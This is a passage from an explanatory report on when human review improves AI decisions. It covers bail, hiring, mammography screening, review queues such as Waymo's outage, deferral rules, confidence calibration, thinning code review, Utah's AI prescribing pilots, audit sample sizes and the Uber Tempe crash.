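The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the gap between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think the gap exists because creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, as they would when approving an invoice, and the person then chose between the two answers.

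In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. So when the AI was stronger, a weaker decision-maker was overruling it, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs because the benchmark is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. This bias is probably too small to explain a shortfall of 0.54.

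These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but a follow-up suggests that newer systems are not making better partners. Earlier evidence hinted that they might be, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. For the follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restricted the search to generative AI and had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better party by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

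Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether the person improved on the model's accuracy. The shortfall of 0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces it to 0.20. There is good evidence of a loss, but the two analyses are too imprecise to show whether it has grown.

Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work had better results against both benchmarks. In the earlier analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Their analysis also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which probably tested models well behind today's best.

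People tend to do better with a stronger model, but the improvement is smaller than the model's own scores suggest. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares two models from 2024, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the more capable GPT-4o. Llama raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o raised them by 24. The gap between the two models was far wider when they worked alone. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o by itself, so a person and a model can do better together than either alone, even when the model is fairly strong.

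Those people talked with the model instead of choosing between two finished answers, and they improved even on questions it couldn't solve alone. A conversation can lead to an answer that neither party started with, a possibility the table of 100 cases doesn't include. A finance manager who asks the agent why two delivery dates differ may get more from it than one who only accepts or rejects its list.

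### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Unlike experimenters, courts can't choose cases with known answers. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court or committed a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended jailing.

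Some judges are more lenient than the algorithm, but that doesn't make them worse at predicting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again if released. The records didn't contain the full answer because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail.

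To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released everyone below a given score, the researchers could see how that whole group behaved. Few judges were that lenient, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for several score cut-offs.

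About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at their release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. Releasing everybody would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with the observed 15.9% among the people judges released. That would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the evidence for this is weak.

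A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crimes. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they had no other legitimate aim that would excuse the result. Sentencing judges have several legitimate aims, so the same method would be much harder to apply to them.

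### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it no less often than their colleagues did, and had about the same experience, politics and demographic profile. The one background difference was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference in performance seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked.

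In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the court records, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to specific warnings from the officer who had prepared the report. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such cases affected the better judges less.

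Judges' skill at overruling the algorithm persisted. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But even after three years of data, the estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to identify the better ones and let only them overrule the algorithm. A finance department would have the same difficulty deciding which managers to trust, unless it tested them on invoices with known answers.

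By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that showed the judge a risk score in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. The judge agreed with the score about 6 percentage points more often when shown it, but made no fewer mistakes. The score's own recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

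The researchers wanted to count the people who had to pay bail unnecessarily. That number equals everyone who would have behaved well if released, minus those who were released and did behave well. Nobody knows the first figure, but because the trial was randomised, it should be about the same in both halves, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one half's errors from the other's. This let them measure the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

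The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed differences of this kind by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk but worse at setting the risk threshold. A county with such an algorithm could keep the ranking and have a person change the threshold once, instead of having people make thousands of separate decisions.

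Advice alone seems to change little, whichever study is the better guide to other courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores, concludes that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Hiring managers who prefer their own candidate

Employers have a similar problem, since they never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, often including several weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. They introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers decide whom to hire.

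Workers hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. But the 445 managers often made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow over one rated green. Hoffman and colleagues calculated that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers made many.

To check whether those managers simply had weak green applicants to choose from, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions saw no measurable gain in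 it.

This evidence is weaker than the bail study's, because firms didn't assign applicants to managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The results compare managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so they don't show that a firm should forbid exceptions altogether. A manager who picks a surgeon or a head of research may also learn far more from an interview than one who hires for a call centre.

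### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is the best evidence that an arrangement of people and AI can improve on expert practice at large scale. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard procedure or to one with AI support. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. The table combines them with figures on detection and workload from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field:

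| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it, with no more false alarms and a little over half the reading. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they include the ones that radiologists missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI support would not raise their number by more than 20%, and it did.

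With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. So most of the extra cancers would have shown up after that, perhaps at the next screening, or might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer early is often valuable, but the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't mean that AI support prevented a matching number of missed cancers from becoming dangerous.

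The trial also does not show that radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to showing this. According to the same review, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the radiologist's contribution to detection may be small.

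### Why the trial may have worked

The AI in the Swedish trial sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each mammogram with low or intermediate risk, and two read each one with high risk. About 90% went to one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which accounts for the whole saving in work.

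The sorting moved radiologists' time from mammograms that were almost certainly healthy to those most likely to contain cancer, without requiring them to accept or reject anything. Vaccaro and colleagues found this division of labour in their more successful experiments. The sorting also made the AI's mistakes less harmful. If the software wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still looked at the image and could call the woman back. The second reading of high-risk images gave some protection against one reader following a false mark.

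The marks probably helped too. The *Ten Years* review describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram throughout, so there was no second reader for the AI to reassign. Radiologists with AI support found 13.8% more cancers and didn't call back significantly more women. The gain in the Swedish trial was 29%, so marking and sorting might each have contributed about half, but the two studies differed in country, readers and software. The Swedish trial alone can't separate the two effects because every woman in the AI group got both.

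The radiologists in the Swedish trial also had reliable software. In the mammogram experiment with planted errors, even very experienced readers followed most of the wrong suggestions, so software that was often wrong would probably have done harm in Sweden as well. The trial tested a reliable model helping trained specialists with a task they do all day, which is very different from helping a crowdworker judge hotel reviews.

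Two other studies also found gains. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that results also depend on which tool a clinic uses and at what point in the screening process.

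### Better models leave less to correct

Suppose the model in the table of 100 cases improves from 90 right answers to 98, while the person still gets 80 right. There may now be only one case that only the person gets right, and 19 that only the model gets right. If the person still keeps their own answer in a quarter of the cases where only the model is right, they will correct about one error and introduce about five. The pair's score then rises only from 91 to 94, which is four points lower than the model would score alone.

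A model's error rate also limits how often anyone should depart from its advice. The accounts agent gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, so a manager who changes 120 of its suggestions can correct at most 50 and must spoil at least 70. Anyone who departs from the advice more than twice as often as the model errs is certain to introduce more errors than they correct. The limit for this agent is 100 changes a day. If it erred only once in 80 invoices, the limit would be 25, and a manager who made 25 changes would have to catch every error to avoid adding to the total.

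So as models improve, people have to overrule them less often and choose better when to do it. Extra information isn't enough, because the hiring managers had interviewed their candidates and still chose badly. The better judges used specific, relevant information, such as whether a defendant could afford the bail. The child-welfare workers who resisted faulty scores could likewise look up the records behind those scores. A company could ask its managers to name a fact that the agent lacked before they overrule it, such as "the warehouse returned half the goods yesterday" rather than "this supplier seems unreliable". Managers will have fewer such facts to offer as companies connect their agents to more of their records.

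How often a manager must be right to justify overriding the agent depends on whether the manager is stopping a payment or releasing one. Suppose a wrong payment costs ten times as much as a wrongful delay. Leaving aside the manager's own time, a manager who holds payments that the agent wanted to make breaks even if right one time in 11, while a manager who releases payments that the agent wanted to hold must be right ten times in 11. A company can therefore let managers stop a payment on a suspicion, but should ask for evidence before they release one.

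## How much review costs, and whether reviewing only some cases is enough

Every case that a person reviews has to wait for that person, so review causes delays and adds to the wage bill. The wait grows much faster than the workload, so it can stay short for months and then become very long.

Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the mean time to clear a case, including the wait:

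mean time in hours = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

If a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour and 48 arrive, the difference is 12, so an average case takes a twelfth of an hour, or 5 minutes, including the wait. With 57 arrivals it takes 20 minutes, and with 59 it takes an hour. Above 60, the backlog grows without limit. Waits are long even below 60 because a reviewer can't use idle minutes to review cases that haven't arrived yet.

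Checking every invoice takes the accounts department 50 hours of work a day, slightly more than six clerks can do in eight hours. Six clerks would fall 40 invoices further behind every day, so the department needs a seventh. If all seven take invoices from one shared queue, an invoice clears in about 6 minutes on average. If each clerk has a separate tray, it takes about 28 minutes, because one clerk may have a pile of invoices while another has none.

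### When every machine asks for help at once

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but the worst delays come when one cause produces many cases at once. If 120 cases arrive in one hour, the reviewer clears 60 and the other 60 wait. Once arrivals fall back to 48 an hour, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by 12 cases an hour, so it lasts another five hours. With 57 arrivals an hour, it would last 20 hours.

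On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

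The failure looks much bigger in the city's figures. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least 63 times, somebody had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's account gives the number of signals its cars crossed but not the number of cars that stalled.

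The two sides agree on the cause. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests had slowed its remote workers and its hotline for emergency services. It declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle. But under almost any assumption, a large surge would cause long waits. For example, if ten workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, and 1,500 cars ask for help within a few minutes, the last car waits two and a half hours.

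The cars made the delay more harmful by stopping while they waited for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He saw an "operational management failure" at the company and no apparent software failure in the cars. Stopping is reasonable for one car, but 1,500 stopped cars can block a city. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each request separately.

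Waymo told the hearing that it now has a kind of triage for urgent problems, but its main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks when it had few cars, and it is now giving the cars information about power cuts so they cross dark junctions more decisively. This will shorten the queue, but cars will also make more of these decisions without a person. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A regulator could, for example, require a company to show that it has enough staff for a city-wide emergency.

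The accounts department could face a similar surge if a change in tax rates made its agent unsure about 600 invoices in one morning. Those invoices could safely wait until the next day, provided the clerks didn't clear the backlog by approving them unread.

### Which cases to refer

Waymo's cars used deferral, handling most junctions alone and referring only some to a person. Chow's rule is the standard way to decide which cases to refer. Under this rule, a system refers a case when the expected loss from the model's answer exceeds the expected loss from the person's answer plus the cost of review.

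The rule amounts to applying the break-even condition to one case at a time. Let q be the probability that the agent is wrong about a particular invoice. If a wrong payment costs $200, the expected loss from letting the agent decide is $200 × q. The clerk from the earlier examples misses half of wrong payments, wrongly stops 3% of right ones at $20 each, and costs $2 per check. The department should therefore refer the invoice when

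200q > 100q + 0.6(1 − q) + 2

which is true when q is above about 2.6%. If a wrong payment would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000, so the department would refer nearly every invoice of that size.

Deferral can save a lot if the agent knows when it might be wrong. Suppose it marks 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices as doubtful, and these contain 40 of its 50 errors:

| Invoices checked | Wrong payments among them | Daily gain from checking |
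|---|---|---|
| 100 doubtful | 40 | $3,764 |
| 900 confident | 10 | −$1,334 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | $2,430 |

Checking only the invoices the agent marks as doubtful gains over $1,300 a day more than checking every invoice, and takes a tenth of the work. But if the agent's marks are no better than chance at picking out errors, the 100 marked invoices contain only five errors, and checking them gains just $243.

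Applying the formula directly requires the agent's reported confidence to be accurate. If the agent reports 99% confidence in an invoice, q is taken to be 1%, which is below the threshold, so the invoice goes through even if the true risk is 20%. A department with records of past invoices can avoid part of this problem by testing which reported confidence works best as a cut-off. The reported confidence then doesn't need to be accurate, as long as the agent is usually less confident when it is wrong.

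### Training a model to hand over cases

Chow's rule compares the model with the person, but a simple confidence threshold depends only on the model. Suppose the agent is wrong about 10% of invoices for goods that the warehouse has returned, and about 10% of invoices with forged letterheads. The clerk spots 90% of the errors about returned goods but only 10% of the forgeries. Referring 100 invoices for returned goods prevents $1,800 in losses, while referring 100 forged invoices prevents $200, which only covers the clerk's time. If the agent is equally unsure about both kinds, a threshold that refers the returned goods will also refer the forgeries.

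A method called learning to defer trains the model and the referral rule together. The training data include both the right answer and a person's decision for each case. During training, the score counts the model's error if the system keeps a case and the person's error if it refers the case. It can also add a penalty for the person's time on referred cases. The system therefore learns to refer returned goods and keep forgeries, so the department would need another safeguard for those. The model can also concentrate on cases that people find hard, because its errors on referred cases no longer count.

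This method needs records of people deciding the same kinds of case, including cases that the model will later decide itself. The rule also reflects how those people worked at the time. If the clerk who knew the warehouse leaves, the system will keep sending returned goods to a successor who may not spot the errors.

### Confident errors never reach the reviewer

A reviewer can catch an error only if the system refers it. The overall catch rate is therefore the share of errors referred multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. The agent in the example refers 40 of its 50 errors and the clerk catches half of those, so the overall catch rate is 40%. If the clerk caught every referred error, the rate would still be only 80%.

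*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems are confidently wrong. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Scale AI, gave 16 systems the same 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to search the record, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate") and state its confidence.

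Even in the half of cases where a system reported the most confidence, between 16.3% and 25.5% of its verdicts were wrong, depending on the system. That half contained about 30% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors and about 44% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with the 50% expected from a random split. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, so an organisation could not use confidence to choose which of those cases to review.

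Agents working on longer tasks also often fail to flag problems. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31%. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a warning prevents one. The results do suggest that a separate program could check for contradictory evidence, such as a delivery note that doesn't match the invoice, and refer some cases for review that the agent would not.

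### How much review a target requires

Chatrath and colleagues then calculated how much human review each system would need. Let r be the share of cases sent to a person, a the accuracy of the verdicts that nobody reviews, and h the accuracy of the reviewed ones. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − r)a + r·h

Raising the confidence threshold sends more cases to people, which increases r. It should also increase a, because the remaining verdicts have the highest confidence scores. If every review costs the same, the cheapest arrangement has the smallest r that keeps R at or above the target.

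The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. A system passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range reached the target. When choosing thresholds, they aimed five percentage points above the target, because a threshold that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it often fails on new ones. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the arrangements passed with this margin and 46% without it.

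GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors, so about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

Comparing systems at one target can mislead, because some report only a few confidence levels and can't be set to exactly the amount of review the target requires. Two other systems were both 66.4% accurate on their own, yet the one with the more informative confidence needed review of 61.9% of cases and the other 33.9%. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 persists at a target of 80%, where GPT-5.4 needed review of 59.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%.

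A target of 76% also allows nearly one verdict in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases for every system. Partial review therefore saved a lot of work on this task only when the target was modest. It could save far more with the accounts agent, which is 95% accurate before any review, provided the cases the agent marks as uncertain are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

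### If the reviewer is less accurate

No clinician reviewed any cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and they repeated the calculation with other values. For the 76% target, this changed the required review considerably:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Systems needing review of every case |
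|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 of 16 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 of 16 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 of 16 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | none |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are perfect. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, more than half of the 16 systems save no review. Less accurate reviewers improve each case less, so the organisation has to send them more cases. This also makes long queues more likely.

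An organisation might discover only after setting the threshold that its reviewers are less accurate than it assumed. If it had assumed they were right 90% of the time, the arrangement chosen for Sonnet 5 would still pass if they were right only 67.7% of the time, but the one chosen for GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. A hospital using GPT-5.4 could therefore no longer be confident of meeting its target if its reviewers were right 75% of the time.

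The 90% figure may well be too high. The dermatology physicians who used CORA gave the right answer 83% of the time, although their questions were different. Referred cases are also the hardest ones for the model, and many may be hard for people too. An organisation can measure h by giving its reviewers referred cases with known answers, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend for future evaluations.

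Referral can depend on the type of verdict or case as well as on confidence. The researchers also tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, along with any yes or no verdict below a confidence threshold. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but it required slightly less review on average, at 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no. Similarly, if the accounts department finds from its records that the agent often gets invoices from new suppliers wrong, it could refer all of them, however confident the agent is.

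### When programmers doubled their output

A company that can't review everything may let review shrink without deciding what to skip. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had asked them to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted.

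| | Before the surge in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers reached the target, and the share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. But the total number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

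The queue behaved as the formula predicts until the company let changes skip it. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to acceptance. This threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them were bypassing careful human review.

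The steady reversal rate is some evidence for reviewing less. If people had been catching many serious errors, a fall in review from 89% to 68% should have let more through, unless the automated reviewers caught them instead. The study can't establish whether people were catching few serious errors or the automated reviewers made up the difference. The reversal rate also doesn't count faults that programmers fix without undoing the change, or code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

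Evidence from other projects also suggests that people review AI-assisted code lightly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted open-source changes made with AI had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. AI-assisted changes from people who had written little of the project were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Chow's rule would normally send more of these contributors' work to a reviewer, unless their changes were much simpler.

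*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI, so the decline in attention isn't confined to AI-written code.

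### Review that thins out with experience

Regulators in Utah have tried to plan the reduction in review. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the product's launch and says it isn't a state endorsement.

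An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If the first account is right, the 250 patients reviewed in real time could include very few people taking drugs from any one class.

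Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians made the assessments. The state has started an independent review.

Physicians can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it only in the first stage of these pilots. The later checks mainly show whether the AI is reliable enough to continue. In the UK, where the regulator's draft guidance doesn't treat spot checks as human involvement, a scheme like this would probably count as fully automated after the first stage.

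### How large a sample has to be

If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen cases is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be 299. This assumes that the physician recognises every error:

| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Highest error rate still plausible if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
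| 299 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.6% |

If the AI makes an error in 1% of cases, there is about a 37% chance that the first 100 patients will include none. A first stage with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the AI is safe to run without prior approval. The 500 patients in the first two stages together provide much better evidence. But a physician who notices only half of the errors would need to check 598 patients, rather than 299, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

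Finding one error doesn't show whether the error rate is acceptable, either. Suppose Utah would tolerate a rate of 1% but wants to stop the pilot at 2%. The state would need about 900 checks to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

A larger weekly sample reveals a new fault sooner. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and an update raises its error rate from almost zero to 1%. A physician who checks 30 cases a week needs ten weeks to check 299 cases, and by then about 100 patients will have received a wrong prescription. With a 10% sample, or 100 cases a week, the physician needs three weeks, and about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription. Returning to the first stage after a major update would be safer, because the earlier checks tested a different version.

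Sampling is least useful for catching rare, disastrous errors. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000, so the accounts department can't rely on a sample to find the $400,000 fraud. It would have to follow Chow's rule and check every payment of that size before sending it.

Sampling is most useful alongside deferral, because a random check can find errors the agent was confident about. Suppose that each day the clerk checks the 100 doubtful invoices and 30 chosen at random from the other 900, which contain ten errors. The extra checks cost $60 a day. If the clerk recognises errors reliably, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors within nine working days. The department can then look for what the missed invoices have in common and start referring similar ones to the clerk.

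## Can written rules cover the cases that matter?

Software rules can check payments without queues or tired reviewers. But a rule stops a bad payment only if somebody foresaw that kind of payment and the software has the facts to recognise it.

### Harm that nobody wrote down

Even on the optimistic estimate from the purchasing test, the accounts department's rules stop only 31 of the agent's 50 daily errors (62%). Stricter enforcement can't stop the other 19, because they break no rule. Somebody first has to notice those errors, work out what they have in common and write another rule.

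Tests tend to hide this gap because the people who write the rules often know what the tests contain, as the AgentSpec researchers did. A company could get a fairer estimate from its own records by writing rules based on the errors from January to June, then counting how many of the errors from July to December those rules would have stopped.

Some harm builds up over many actions that are each acceptable alone. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that should recommend professional help when a user is at risk of self-harm. A fixed rule can block a reply that encourages self-harm, but the chatbot may still fail to act when the warning signs appear gradually over several messages. In accounts, a fraudster who knows about a $10,000 payment limit can send 45 bills for $9,000 each. A daily cap for each recipient prevents this if all the bills come from one supplier,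 but not if they come from 45 different suppliers.

A company can reduce the problem by forbidding everything that no rule allows. If the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, a fraud by an unknown company fails even if nobody foresaw it, but every honest new supplier also has to wait for approval. This approach is much harder to use in a driverless car, which constantly encounters things that nobody has listed and would rarely reach its destination if it stopped for all of them.

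### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars did roughly the opposite. If the software couldn't identify an object, it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This is the crash for which the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The official report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did:

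| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It changes to "other", and the software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It changes to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
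| 0.2 | 41 mph | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop easily, but it didn't, partly because a rule was missing. Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Those positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. Without them, the software kept predicting that she was standing still or moving along the next lane.

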